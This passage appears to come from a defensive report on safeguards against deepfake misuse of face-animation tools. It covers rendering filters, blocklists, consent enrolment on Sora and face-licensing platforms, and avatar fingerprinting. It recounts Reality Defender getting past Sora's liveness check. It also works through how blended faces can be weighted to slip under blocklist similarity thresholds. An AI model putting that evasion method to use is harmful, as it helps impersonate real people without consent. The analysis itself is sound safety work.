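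The user may not even need a conventional rig. *GHARP* (Benlalah, Johari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Apple that takes one to four pictures of a person and 51 ARKit weights per frame, nearly the same file that a sealed retargeting tool would export. The first stage runs once for each person and combines the pictures into about 65,000 small coloured blobs that together look like the head from any angle. In the second stage, a small network uses the weights to calculate how the blobs should change for each expression, which takes 1.45 milliseconds per frame on an iPhone 17 Pro, not counting rendering. The weights can come from somebody else's face, and the team demonstrates this.

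*3DiFACE* (Thambiraja, Prinzler et al., 2025) describes a program that turns speech into offsets for each point of a 3D face, at 30 frames a second, and lets an animator hold some frames fixed and regenerate the rest. The paper acknowledges that, with a cloned voice, the output could drive digital avatars and be useful for identity theft or cyberbullying. The program can also learn how a particular person moves when speaking, so its motion data can imitate that person's manner without including a picture. It needs only a short video of the person, with good results from 30 to 60 seconds and the best from about 100.

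How easily an abuser can obtain the realistic head matters a great deal, and several research papers treat the difficulty as a safeguard. *TexAvatars* (2025) argues that its photorealistic heads are much less likely to be misused than those from methods that need only a few images, because making one requires a controlled multi-camera recording of the person making many expressions. *FreeTalk* (2026), which animates 3D meshes from speech, makes a similar point about needing a 3D scan but concedes that the risk remains. *Large-Scale High-Quality 3D Gaussian Head Reconstruction from Multi-View Captures* (2026) also requires studio recordings, but warns that later applications could use the technique for fraud or harassment.

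This safeguard is already weakening. *OMG-Avatar* (2026) and the system by Kim and colleagues each build an animatable head from one image. GHARP can too, although using four images gives a closer likeness, raising its identity-preservation score from 0.62 to 0.67, where 1 is a perfect match. GHARP also requires the camera's position and settings. A photograph from social media doesn't come with that information, so an abuser would have to estimate it, and Benlalah and colleagues note that errors in the estimate could spoil the result.

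Whether returning only animation controls rules out a misuse depends on what else the user has. Someone with only the sealed tool and an image editor gets no likeness of a real person, so the limit works for them. Someone who already has a realistic, rigged head of a real person could have animated it by hand, but slowly and probably badly. With the tool, they can produce a fluent performance in an evening, so they can make harmful files they couldn't make before. No restriction on the export format can prevent this, because the abuser uses the same file that animators need. The tool would have to recognise the real person's likeness when the user loads the head, and even that would fail if the user exported the motion for a cartoon character and then transferred it to the head.

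Returning only controls still helps, even when another program can do the rendering. OMG-Avatar extracts expressions directly from a driving video, so a fraudster who has it can film themselves and has little need for an animator's tool. The tool would add more polished motion or, if it works from speech, motion that nobody has to act out. It would not supply the convincing likeness, which is the scarce part of the fraud, and releasing it doesn't put another face-swapping model into circulation. The makers of the renderer are in a much better position to ask whose face is being animated, since the user has to give them a picture of it.

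### Tools that have to return pictures

Some products need to show pictures, such as a phone app that turns its user into a talking robot. Apple's *Tracking and visualizing faces* includes a small example in which ARKit's values move a simple robot's face to match the user's, much as in Animoji. The app generates images, but only of a character its maker has drawn, and controlling the robot's expression doesn't let the user turn it into a real person.

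If the faces have to be realistic, the maker can also limit users to prepared scenes. For example, a greetings service with 50 licensed actors and 200 scenes can produce 10,000 different clips. At 20 seconds each, one employee could watch all of them in about 56 hours and remove anything objectionable before launch. Users can then choose only from reviewed clips, so the service doesn't need a classifier to judge their requests.

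This only works while the list stays closed. If customers can type their own script, nobody can review every result in advance. Limiting the actor to approved words is not enough either, because 1,000 words allow a quadrillion five-word sequences, and a user can splice the clips together in a video editor. Approving whole sentences is safer, though a user may still be able to cut out a "not". Restricting the actor to a fixed pose and a neutral background prevents some sexual or violent scenes, but fraud requires little more than a talking face.

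Companies with fixed libraries also face commercial pressure to expand them. Autodesk launched MotionMaker in June 2025 with standard movements for two human figures and a dog. The tool animated bodies rather than faces, and Autodesk had not limited the movements for safety. Autodesk's *AI-Powered MotionMaker for Animation* (2025) called training on the user's own data and adding new actions the "number one request", and Maya had the feature by July 2026. Training happens entirely on the customer's computer, and Autodesk receives neither the data nor the resulting models. This protects a studio's work but prevents Autodesk from checking what customers have added. A company that fixes its library to prevent abuse should expect similar requests from honest customers.

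A more flexible product has to inspect pictures as it makes them. For ordinary generated video, the provider can scan the finished clip before showing it to anyone, but live video leaves no time for this. *Moderation in Real Time* (McDowell, 2026) describes the system that Runway, a video-generation company, has designed and tested for its coming live models. The stream begins only if the user's input passes a fast check. While the user watches, the system sends frames to a classifier and halts the stream if the classifier finds prohibited content. The system then checks the whole video before the user can download or share it, because a frame that looks fine alone may be a problem in context.

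Reviewing the live frames takes less than half a second on average. In Runway's tests, the first check stopped most of the worst material, but borderline inputs sometimes produced glimpses of nudity before the stream stopped. At 30 frames a second, half a second is 15 frames, which a screen recorder can capture. McDowell reports the delay but gives no figures for how often the classifier misses something or stops a harmless stream.

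Even a fast and accurate content scanner may not detect impersonation. In a fraudulent video call, the frames show a clothed person talking calmly, which gives the scanner no reason to flag them, and the victim watches them live, before any check on downloads. To stop the call, the system would need to know whether the face belongs to a real person and whether that person has agreed to its use.

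## Keeping real people's faces out

A tool's maker can try to check whether the target face belongs to a real person before the tool animates it. Girbig and colleagues proposed a filter that rejects photographs and a model trained to fail on real faces. The maker can also use a blocklist, in which case the tool compares the target face with stored pictures of people it must not animate.

Filters, blocklists and trained failures all apply only to the target face. The driver is normally a real actor on camera, so rejecting photographed faces there too would block nearly every job. Filters and blocklists inspect the target picture before it reaches the model, whereas a trained failure happens inside the model as it generates the output. Training a filter requires many renderings and photographs, and a trained failure requires both, plus the usual animation data. A blocklist needs at least one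 picture of each person it protects.

### Telling a rendering from a photograph

Girbig and colleagues thought such a filter was feasible because the target face in their pipeline is always a 3D model, but they did not build one. Forensic researchers have built similar classifiers to detect computer graphics passed off as photographs. They train a network on thousands of labelled pictures until it can label new ones from faint traces, such as camera sensor noise or the way a rendering program handles light on a surface.

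Each rendering program leaves its own traces, so a classifier may fail on renderings from a program it was not trained on. Quan, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learn with Diversity and from Harder Samples*, collected about 1,600 pictures from each of four programs. They trained networks on photographs and one program's renderings, then tested them on all four. Their best network, trained on renderings from Artlantis, had an error rate of 1.3% on the Artlantis test and 10.1% to 14.6% on the other three. These figures average the error rates for photographs and renderings. The photographs came from the same sources throughout, so the additional errors were almost certainly renderings misclassified as photographs. On the test with the highest error rate, the network probably misclassified more than a quarter of the renderings. An animation tool that used such a classifier to block photographs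 would also refuse some characters that honest studios had rendered with a program missing from its training data.

The team reduced the problem by altering renderings very slightly, until the network almost classified them as photographs, then training it on them with the correct label, "rendering". In the examples they show, no pixel changed by more than four brightness levels out of 255. Errors on the three unfamiliar programs fell to between 4.3% and 7.3%, while the error on Artlantis rose to 2.8%.

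Chen, Yin and colleagues (2025) present a more recent classifier in *Improving the Generalization and Robustness of Computer-Generated Image Detection*. They used 142,336 pictures, half of them photographs and half from games, films, 3D models and AI generators, and kept a fifth for testing. During training, the program makes two altered versions of each picture. One may have different blur, brightness or contrast. The other keeps the strength of each spatial frequency but mixes the phase, which carries most of the visible content, with that of another picture of the same class. The network learns to give both versions similar internal codes, so it relies less on what the picture shows.

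This classifier was right on 95.1% of the test pictures from its own collection. On four collections it had not trained on, its accuracy ranged from 87.9% to 96.8% and averaged 91.8%. The best earlier method fell from 91.5% to an average of 81.6% on the same test. Ordinary file compression reduced the classifier's accuracy more than the new collections did. Saving the pictures as JPEGs at quality 70 lowered it from 95.1% to 80.3%. Anyone can do that in an image editor, and many legitimate files have gone through similar compression. The published figure combines both kinds of error, so we can't tell from it whether compression mainly makes the classifier accept photographs or reject renderings.

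Neither team gives separate results for faces. *Finding AI-Generated Faces in the Wild* tests faces, but they come from AI generators, not 3D software. Its detector caught 84.5% of the fakes from generators outside its training set, but the rate ranged from 19.4% for Midjourney to 99.5% for a generator called EG3D. An average over many sources can therefore hide one whose fakes the detector mostly misses.

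*Distinguishing Natural and Computer-Generated Images using Multi-Colorspace fused EfficientNet* (2021) points out that a classifier with only two categories, photographs and computer graphics, has no correct category for AI-generated pictures. Chen's team counted them as computer-generated, which makes sense in forensics. An animation tool that did the same would accept an AI-generated picture of a real politician because it is not a photograph.

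### The cost of mistaken refusals

Even a filter that is usually right can refuse more allowed jobs than prohibited ones. Suppose a tool prohibits photographs of real people, and 1% of the 100,000 jobs it receives use them. If the filter catches 95% of those and wrongly refuses 2% of the rest, it refuses 950 prohibited jobs and 1,980 allowed ones.

| Jobs | Refused | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 with a photograph of a real person | 950 | 50 |
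| 99,000 legitimate | 1,980 | 97,020 |

Fifty photographs get through, and about two thirds of the refusals (1,980 of 2,930) are mistaken. Legitimate jobs outnumber the others by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many mistaken refusals.

These assumed rates are optimistic for unfamiliar material. With the threshold set to make the two error rates equal, Chen's team measured an average error rate of 9.9% on the four outside collections. At that rate, the tool would let through about 99 photographs and refuse about 9,800 legitimate jobs, so more than nine in ten refusals would be mistaken. Making the threshold stricter or looser reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

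Having staff check the refused pictures would not help much. *Exposing Computer Generated Images by Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) describes an experiment in which untrained people tried to spot the computer-generated images among 60 pictures of people and were right about half the time. In *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds*, Gilbert (2026) reports that current AI-generated faces fool even people with exceptional face-recognition skills.

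A reviewer could learn more from the animator's project file than from the target picture, because an honest user has a rigged 3D character and a photograph has no rig. The tool could even accept only rigged characters and render the target picture itself, so that every picture came from a familiar renderer. Nobody could then submit a photograph directly, and an abuser would first have to turn it into a 3D head.

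### A model trained to fail

Training the model to fail on real people's faces addresses Girbig and colleagues' worry that users might disconnect a filter, because the refusal is in the same weights that animate the face. The researchers concede that there is a case for the filter being safer, but don't say why. A filter is easier to maintain, because its maker can measure its errors, adjust its threshold or replace it when a new renderer appears without retraining the model.

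The simplest way to train the failure would be to include photographs in the training set and make a black image the correct answer for each of them. The training program would then minimise

total error = animation error on renderings + λ × difference from black on photographs

where λ sets how much the refusals count. The network still has to separate renderings from photographs, and it has the same faint traces to go on as a filter. An unfamiliar renderer could therefore turn a legitimate character black, and a recompressed photograph might come out animated.

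Most existing models would also need considerable retraining, because their makers trained them on real people. *FlashPortrait* (2025), a program that animates portraits, tends to replace the face of a game avatar or mythological figure with a more realistic human one. A toolmaker who starts from such a model has to improve how it animates characters like these and also stop it from working on real people's faces.

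Training a model to fail on a restricted kind of data is called non-transferable learning. According to *SOPHON* (2024), the first such method lowers a network's performance on the restricted data and pushes its internal representations of permitted and restricted data apart. *Non-Transferable Learning* (2021) tested the idea on pictures of digits. In one experiment, the network worked well only on pictures that came from the permitted source and carried a special patch. Its accuracy on other pictures was at most 42.7%.

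That would make a digit reader useless, since its owner could not trust the answers. The same failure rate would not much hinder someone making deepfakes, who can see which attempts worked and discard the rest. The patch is still interesting for a tool that renders its own target pictures, because the tool could add the patch to each rendering and the model would fail on anything without it. But a user who extracted the patch from the program could add it to photographs.

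A model's failure on restricted data may also be easy to undo. In *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning*, Hong, Xiang and Liu (2025) compared five methods on two collections of small photographs under 15 attacks, and warn that attacks can destroy the mechanism. *SOPHON* is designed to make a model resist retraining on the restricted data as well as fail on it. *IMMA* (2023) applies a related approach, which it calls immunisation, to text-to-image models. It looks for weights from which further training for a harmful purpose works poorly. Its tests cover imitating art styles, restoring erased concepts and learning new personal concepts, and it lists the copying of celebrities' images among the harms it aims to address.

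A retargeting tool needs a network that animates rendered faces well and reliably returns nothing for photographed ones. No one seems to have published a test of whether a network can do both, and success with digits or art styles is weak evidence that it can.

### Refusing particular people

A blocklist typically relies on the numerical signatures that face-recognition networks produce. The program compares the signature of the target face, a, with each stored signature, b, by calculating the cosine of the angle between them:

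similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

If the similarity to anyone on the list exceeds a threshold, the tool refuses the job. Unlike the rendering filter, this check can catch a realistic 3D model of a listed actor as well as a photograph. It does not protect people who are not on the list.

Extending the list increases the number of chance matches. If an invented face has a probability f of matching any one person by accident, and the comparisons are independent, the probability that it matches somebody on a list of N people is

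1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

With f at one in 100,000, a list of 1,000 people would block about 1% of invented characters, a list of 10,000 about 10%, and a list of a million nearly all of them. Protecting the general public this way would require a far more selective network, and the toolmaker would have to collect face data from millions of people who had never used the tool.

Protection tends to start with people whose employers or representatives can complain. Shortly after the launch of Seedance 2.0, a video generator from TikTok's owner ByteDance, users posted clips with the likenesses of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt. After the studios complained, ByteDance promised stronger safeguards for intellectual property and likenesses, Screen Daily reported. The successor to Seedance 2.0 accepts up to 30 pictures, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips as reference material for one generation, according to ByteDance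 Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026). A product that accepts so much reference material can hardly block every photograph, so its maker needs some way to recognise particular people and characters.

Chen (2026), in *ByteDance agrees to reel in its AI models to protect Hollywood IPs*, reports that ByteDance signed a memorandum of understanding with the Motion Picture Association, the studios' trade body, in August 2026. TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026) describes new safeguards that followed the dispute. WorldPing's *After Chaos Of Cruise Vs Pitt AI Deepfakes*, a summary of a story in the trade publication Deadline, cites research in which Seedance 2.5 blocked attempts to copy Hollywood material. The summary does not identify the researchers, the requests they tried or the proportion that failed. It provides some evidence that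 the safeguards work on Hollywood material, but little about how well they hold up against persistent users and none about whether they protect private individuals.

Many victims are private individuals. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026) cites a news report that South Korea's education ministry counted 799 students and 31 teachers as victims of deepfake videos in one year. A list negotiated with film studios would not have included them. They would get more protection from a rendering filter, which rejects photographs whether or not the person is famous, or from a rule that admits only faces whose owners have agreed.

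People can also alter their own pictures before posting them. *Silence is Golden* (2025) presents a program called Silencer, which makes small changes to a portrait so that the mouth stays closed when someone tries to animate the picture from a voice recording. This works without a list or the toolmaker's help. But it targets only generators that animate a face from sound, and it can't protect untreated copies already online.

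### What counts as a real face

A rendering filter classifies how someone made a picture, and a blocklist measures whom the picture resembles. Neither quite determines whether the face is real, and some characters that animators use don't fit clearly under either check.

A rendering filter should accept a photorealistic invented character, but the more realistic the character is, the more likely the filter is to mistake it for a photograph. The character may also be partly based on a real person. *Pixel Cube* (2026) reports that MetaHuman, a system for making realistic characters in Unreal Engine, offers 66 preset characters that come from scans of real people. An animator who gives one of them a new hairstyle and a name is still using part of a real person's face. The filter should probably accept these presets, since they exist for animators to use, but it would treat a stolen scan the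 same way.

Even a filter that perfectly recognised renderings would accept every digital double, with or without the person's consent, because a digital double is a rendering of a real person. Making one takes too little time to be much of a barrier. In the comparison in *3D Engine-ready Photorealistic Avatars via Dynamic Textures* (2025), a professional modeller typically needed two to three hours to build a likeness with MetaHuman's editor, and programs that work from a single portrait are even faster.

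A more specialised filter might be able to recognise a 3D head that came from a photograph. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Source-Face Authenticity Detection for 3D Gaussian Heads Reconstructed from a Single Portrait*. A detector had to judge from a single picture of a 3D head whether the original portrait was real or fake. They used five different programs to turn real portraits from five collections and fake ones from nine generators into 3D heads, then rendered the heads from several angles. This produced 361,469 pictures of 16,372 people, real and synthetic, and nobody in the test set also appeared in the training set.

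Seven existing detectors were right 70.7% to 85.2% of the time, and the team's own detector reached 89.5%. It correctly classified 90.8% of heads from real portraits and 98.3% of heads from faces made by a text-to-image generator. A toolmaker who refused every head it classified as real would let through about one real person in 11 and wrongly refuse about one generated face in 58. The detector did at least as well on an unfamiliar generator, with an accuracy of 96.5%.

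The labels don't quite match the toolmaker's purpose, though. Gao and colleagues count a portrait as fake if software has swapped the face or changed a real person's expression, but either kind can still show a recognisable real person. An abuser could run a victim's photograph through an expression-transfer program, and a detector that correctly classified the result as fake would admit it. A studio with a licensed double of an actor has the opposite problem, because the detector would refuse the actor's face despite the licence. No analysis of the picture can show whether a double is licensed.

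A cartoon of a living politician is easier to judge. The rendering filter accepts it because it is plainly not a photograph. A blocklist may well miss it too, because caricature exaggerates the proportions that a network trained on photographs relies on. Viewers recognise the politician immediately but are unlikely to mistake the cartoon for a recording, so it is of little use for fraud or false quotations. Refusing it would mainly obstruct satire. Sexual cartoons of the politician would remain possible, and blocking them would require checking the scene as well as the face.

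Faces blended from several people's features are the hardest to keep out. In November 2026, a short video circulated in China whose character looked and sounded strikingly like the actor Peng Yuchang. Jiang (2026), in *AI face blending makes it harder to trace unauthorized use, expert warns*, reports that Peng's studio alleged that his features had been used without permission in AI training and face blending. A blending program converts several faces into lists of numbers, takes a weighted average and generates a new face from the result. Yang Jinwei, who works on detecting AI content at the Beijing company RealAI, said some creators keep a public figure recognisable to viewers but change details to get past platforms' comparisons with original photographs.

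A small calculation shows why this can work. Suppose the signatures of three unrelated people are at right angles to one another and have the same length, and that the generated face keeps the averaged signature. If the creator gives the first person a weight of 0.5 and the others 0.3 and 0.2, the blend's similarity to the first person is

0.5 / √(0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.81

With equal weights, the similarity score falls to about 0.58 for each of the three faces. A blocklist with a threshold of 0.6 would refuse the first blend and accept the second. If the toolmaker lowers the threshold, the list also blocks more strangers who look like somebody on it. The creator can adjust the weights until the program accepts the face, and check by eye whether it still looks like the actor.

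Li Yunkai, an intellectual property lawyer whom Jiang quotes, said that whether an image infringes someone's portrait rights also depends on whether ordinary members of the public can identify the person, and that an exact match is unnecessary. He suggested that comments under a video could help settle this, but they appear only after the video is posted, which is too late for any check on the target face.

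## Admitting only faces whose owners have agreed

A picture can't show whether its subject has agreed to be animated, so the maker of a face-animation tool has to ask the person. One way to do this is consent enrolment, in which people prove who they are, record their face and state who may use it. The tool then animates only people who have enrolled.

Enrolment protects even people who have never heard of the tool, while a blocklist protects only the people on it. Enrolment also avoids the chance matches that make long blocklists impractical, because the software compares the target face with only one stored signature, that of the person the user claims to be animating.

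Invented characters have no owner who could enrol, so an animation tool needs some way to decide which faces require consent. It could exempt cartoons and the characters in its own library, and require an enrolled person for every other realistic human face. A studio with an original photorealistic character would then have to show where the character came from, perhaps by submitting its project files for the tool's staff to review.

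### From a face scan to a permission

Enrolment typically has five steps:

1. The person records their face from several angles, and often their voice. If the tool generates video, this recording also supplies the likeness.
2. A liveness check looks for signs that a living person is in front of the camera, rather than a photograph or a replayed video. For example, the app may ask for a head turn or a phrase that it has just picked at random.
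3. The service links the recording to an account. It may also compare the face with an identity document.
4. The person decides who may use the face and, in some systems, for what.
5. The person can later withdraw permission. The service then stops making new clips and may delete the old ones.

A complete procedure has to check four things: that a live person is in front of the camera, that it is the person claimed, that this person agrees to be animated, and that they agree to the particular performance. A service can check one of these without checking the others. A fraudster with a stolen passport is a live person, but not the one named in the passport. A woman who scans her face to open a bank account is who she claims to be, but she has not agreed to have her face animated in a film. An actor who has agreed to be animated as a doctor may not agree to advertise pills.

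If the liveness check reliably confirms that the recorded face belongs to the person at the camera, the service can accept that person's permission without knowing their name. It needs the name mainly to trace abuse and settle disputes. But if an impostor can fool the check, a service that doesn't collect names has no other safeguard.

A person can be tricked into recording their face, so the tool needs a separate step to confirm that they agree to its use. Lyrebird's requirement that speakers read out particular phrases could also serve this purpose. The phrase could state the permission, including who will use the face and for what.

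### OpenAI's Sora

Sora was an app that generated short videos from written prompts. OpenAI launched it on 30 September 2025 with a feature called "cameos", later renamed "characters", which let users put themselves and their friends into videos. OpenAI wrote in *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) that it aimed to give people control of their likeness "end-to-end".

To create a cameo, a user scanned their face and passed a liveness check. The user then chose one of four permission levels, which OpenAI's *Characters* lists as only me, people I approve, mutuals (users who follow each other), and everyone. Owners could revoke access at any time, and could see and delete any video that included their cameo, even other users' unpublished drafts. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025), the app notified owners when somebody used their cameo.

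This design was strong because a user never supplied a picture of the friend. The user selected the friend's character and wrote a prompt, and Sora took the likeness from the friend's own recording. With no uploaded face to inspect, the design avoided the errors of rendering filters and blocklists. If the recording was genuine and the app had no other source of faces, nobody could animate a person who had not enrolled.

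*OpenAI's Sora Underscores the Growing Threat of Deepfakes* (Ostrovsky, 2025) reports that Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, got past Sora's identity check within 24 hours for every person it tried to impersonate. OpenAI replied that the researchers had built a sophisticated system, while Reality Defender's chief executive thought a bright tenth-grader could have managed it. Reality Defender has a commercial interest in the result, but OpenAI did not dispute that the check had failed. The targets were all notable people, so the test is weaker evidence of how well the check protected private individuals.

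The second failure bypassed enrolment. The actor Bryan Cranston's voice and likeness appeared in Sora videos without his consent, even though OpenAI's policy required people to opt in. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens Sora 2 safeguards after Bryan Cranston's likeness appears without consent* reports that OpenAI called these videos "unintentional generations" and strengthened its safeguards after talks with Cranston and his union. The model had presumably learned his appearance during training, so it could draw him without a recording. A retargeting tool is less exposed to this problem if its model needs the target face as an input and cannot produce one from a name.

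OpenAI later let Sora users make characters from short clips of pets and objects. eWeek's *OpenAI Brings Character Cameos to Sora* says that the feature was not meant for making characters of people. It gave the app a second way to take in a likeness, which was safe only if it kept human faces out. Detecting a human face is easier than identifying whose it is, and the app can reject every human face because the feature has no legitimate use for them.

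Programmers who used the Sora 2 model through OpenAI's programming interface (API) initially had stricter limits than users of the app. A thread on the company's developer forum, *Sora 2 API*, quotes the rules from October 2025. The API could not generate real people, and it rejected input images with human faces. It had no cameo feature, so these limits applied even to people who had consented. A blanket ban is simpler to enforce than a consent check, but it excludes people who want to animate themselves.

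### Taking the user's word

By March 2026, Sora users could make videos from photographs of family and friends after attesting that everyone shown had consented, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026).

The characters feature let a user make a clip of someone only if a recording of that person was already in the system. To make a video from an uploaded photograph, the user only had to say that the person in it had agreed. The user got the same video whether or not this was true, so for these pictures OpenAI had replaced an interface limit with a usage policy.

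The person in the photograph also lost the protections that came with a character, such as being able to review and delete videos of it. Someone else could upload a picture of a person who had no character or even an account, and that person might never learn that the video existed.

OpenAI also applied stricter content filters to these videos than to those with characters, and even stricter ones to pictures of children and people who looked young. Shared videos always carried watermarks. The attestation may have deterred some users, and it gave OpenAI clear grounds for banning those who lied. But content filters, like Runway's scanner for live video, are poorly suited to catching impersonation.

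OpenAI said it made the change to allow more creative expression and connection. Strict enrolment is inconvenient for a family video, because every relative has to install the app and scan their face. The maker of any consent-based tool will probably hear this complaint, and the easiest way to satisfy it is to accept the user's word that the others have agreed. A less damaging compromise would be to send each person in the photograph a link where they could scan their face and agree without opening an account.

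News that OpenAI was closing Sora came on 24 March 2026, one day after the date on that safety page. The app closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* says the API will close on 24 September. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributes the decision largely to the computing power Sora used. MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026) adds that restrictions on celebrity likenesses had reduced interest in the app. Because the closure has at least two possible explanations, it is poor evidence that users reject consent checks.

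### Agreeing to a particular performance

Choosing who may use a face does not limit what they may do with it. Sora gave owners some control over how their faces were used through written instructions, such as a ban on violent or political content. OpenAI also offered a strict mode for users the owner did not follow, which limited embarrassing scenes and major changes to the person's appearance, and kept characteristics such as religion and gender presentation broadly consistent.

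A person's instructions about how their face may be used have to anticipate the misuse. If they forbid only violent and political videos, a video in which they recommend a bad investment is still allowed. Deleting a video is too late if the user who generated it has already seen it. Sora did not let users download drafts containing characters, but they could still record the screen.

A tool could instead hold each finished clip on its server until the face's owner approves it. This comes closest to consent to a performance, but it takes time. If a series needs 500 shots and the owner spends two minutes on each, the review takes almost 17 hours. That may be reasonable for an actor in a leading role, since acting in the scenes would have taken longer. It is less practical for companies that sell talking avatars of employees, because customers may write a new script every day. Those companies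 could ask employees to approve topics or complete scripts, and let them see the finished videos.

Chinese platforms that license faces for AI-generated dramas ask for permission more often than Sora did. They first appeared around May 2026, according to Sixth Tone's *Chinese Users Find Little Money in 'Selling' Their Faces to AI* (2026). Registration usually involves a real-name check, photographs and a price for each use. Some platforms also require people to specify the roles and scenes they will accept, such as villains, deaths or romance. A producer then requests permission for a single use or project. The platform issues the authorisation and releases the materials only if the person accepts within 24 hours.

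Up to that point, the producer cannot get the materials from the platform without the person's approval. Afterwards, the producer can use them in other software, where only the contract limits the result, and it may not limit it much. In *Rent your face for AI dramas?* (Li, 2026), Li Yunkai, the lawyer who commented on the blended faces, warns that one authorisation could cover several productions, the training of AI models, or sub-licensing to other companies. He is also concerned that people may not understand what they are signing. The Lowy Institute's *Losing face?* likewise argues that a face licensed for one advertisement can be reused indefinitely.

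A platform could avoid much of this by keeping the photographs, generating the scenes on its own servers, and returning only finished clips for the project the person had accepted. A producer could still edit those clips or use them as reference material elsewhere, but would not start with clean pictures of the face from every side.

Even specific permission may not be entirely free. The World of Chinese (2026) describes Xing Tang, an extra at the Hengdian film studios, who is tempted to sell her likeness because she can't afford to turn down work. She hesitates because she would be giving up her face before audiences had seen it. Liveness checks cannot detect such pressures.

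Sixth Tone reports that an ordinary person typically earns about 100 yuan ($15) a video before the platform takes roughly 30%, and many people have received no requests. Producers mostly want celebrities and popular short-drama performers, and they can invent a face when they need an unknown one.

Some producers have apparently used real faces without asking. In April 2026, RTÉ carried an AFP report about a stylist who had posted photographs of himself in costume online and later recognised himself as a "sleazy" villain in an AI drama. *Chinese actress Zhao Liying's lawsuit spotlights AI misuse* (Li, 2026) reports that Zhao has sued the operator of Hongguo, a short-drama app, over alleged use of her likeness. A licensed library can't prevent such cases because it controls only its own files. The producer's generator would also have to require a licence before accepting a face.

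### Replacing everyone who has not agreed

A tool can replace a face that lacks permission with an invented one instead of refusing it. Çiftçi, Yuksek and Demir (2022) designed a photo-sharing network on this principle in *My Face My Choice*. When someone uploads a group photograph, the software replaces every face by default and shows the real ones only to viewers who have permission to see them.

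For each real face, the program calculates a signature of 512 numbers and compares it with the signatures of 10,000 synthetic faces. It randomly picks one of the synthetic faces that differ most from the original while roughly matching its age and gender. A face swapper then puts the chosen face into the photograph.

Çiftçi and colleagues propose three ways to manage permission. Each handles consent and storage differently.

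| Model | Who decides whether a face is visible | What the system has to store |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure by proxy | The person who uploads the photograph | Only the altered photograph |
| Explicit authorisation | Each person, after someone tags them | A permanent copy of the real faces and the altered photograph |
| Access rules | Each person, separately for different viewers | The owners' rules and more versions of the photograph |

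Disclosure by proxy has the same weakness as Sora's photo uploads, because one user speaks for everyone in the picture. The other two models let each person decide, but the platform has to store more sensitive material. It must keep the real faces in case someone grants permission later, and anyone who broke into the server could steal them.

The team tested the replacements on 1,282 faces in 193 party photographs, using seven face-recognition programs. They report that accuracy fell by an average of 61%, which means the programs still matched the altered face to the original person 39% of the time. This match rate ranged from 16% for one program to 55% for two others. The programs matched the chosen synthetic faces themselves to the originals only about 2% of the time, so most of the remaining resemblance must have come from the swap, which keeps the original's pose, expression and surroundings.

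An animation tool could apply the same default to uploaded pictures. If a user submitted a photograph of a colleague who had not enrolled, the tool would animate an invented person of similar age. For users who just needed a face, this would be more useful than a refusal. But the invented face could still look too much like the colleague, and the method can miss small or angled faces. In a photo network, a missed face stays visible. An animation tool could handle that error more safely by refusing any picture in which it found no face to replace.

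### Recognising the driver by their movements

On a video call, people often need to know whether the right person is controlling an avatar. The person it depicts may have agreed to the avatar for their own use, while an impostor supplies the expressions. A deepfake detector does not help, because the picture is synthetic either way.

Avatar fingerprinting tries to identify the person controlling an animated face from characteristic movements, such as raising the left eyebrow more than the right or smiling while talking. Expression-transfer programs copy these habits to the target face. *Avatar Fingerprinting for Authorized Use of Synthetic Talking-Head Videos*, by Prashnani, Nagano and colleagues at NVIDIA, describes the first system designed to recognise them in the finished video.

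The program locates 126 points on the face in each frame and measures the distance between every pair, 7,875 in all. A network turns the distances from 71 successive frames into a signature. During training, it learns to give similar signatures to clips with the same driver, whatever face they show, and different ones to clips with different drivers. The team also trains it to treat a clip with shuffled frames as if it had a different driver, so that it has to learn the sequence of movements as well as individual expressions.

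The test covered 35 people who were not in the training data. For each person's face, the system had to separate clips driven by that person from clips driven by others. It reached an average AUC (area under the curve) of 0.85, or 0.83 with generators that were new to it. An AUC of 0.85 means that the system ranks a random pair of one genuine and one impostor clip correctly 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

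Chapariniya, Odobez and colleagues (2026), in *Micro-Expression-Aware Avatar Fingerprinting via Inter-Frame Feature Differencing*, work directly from the pixels. Their network describes each frame with a set of numbers, then subtracts each frame's description from the next one's. Suppose the description at time t is the sum of a fixed appearance a and a changing movement m(t). The subtraction gives

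[a + m(t + 1)] − [a + m(t)] = m(t + 1) − m(t)

The appearance of the target face cancels out, and only the change in movement remains. On the same collection of videos, this raised the AUC to 0.877, compared with 0.853 for the NVIDIA method. The table shows how much accuracy depends on movement and clip length. The papers do not report error rates at a fixed threshold, so the last column is an estimate. It assumes that the scores of genuine and impostor clips follow bell curves of equal width, and that the threshold is set so that both kinds of error are equally common.

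| Input | Length of clip | AUC | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single frame | – | 0.610 | 42% |
| 64 frames without subtraction | 2.6 seconds | 0.649 | 39% |
| 16 frames with subtraction | 0.6 seconds | 0.813 | 26% |
| 64 frames with subtraction | 2.6 seconds | 0.877 | 21% |
| 128 frames with subtraction | 5.1 seconds | 0.891 | 19% |

Even with the longest clip, the system would reject almost one genuine driver in five and accept almost one impostor in five. These error rates are far too high for it to control access by itself. It might be useful as a warning during a call, where it could combine evidence over several minutes, but the team has not yet tested this.

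The systems may also perform worse in practice than in these tests. The test videos came from three generators that predate the current diffusion models, and Chapariniya and colleagues did not test attackers who deliberately suppress or imitate the movements. They cite other work in which such systems partly learned to recognise the collection a clip came from instead of the driver. *Leveraging Avatar Fingerprinting* (Pedrouzo-Rodriguez, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) tested newer generators, including LivePortrait. Drivers' habits survived in the synthetic videos, but the systems remained "highly sensitive" to a change of generator or source recordings.

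*Audio Avatar Fingerprinting* (2026) extends the idea to cloned voices. A cloning program takes a sample of the target voice and a recording of someone speaking, and the paper's aim is to determine whether both came from the same person.

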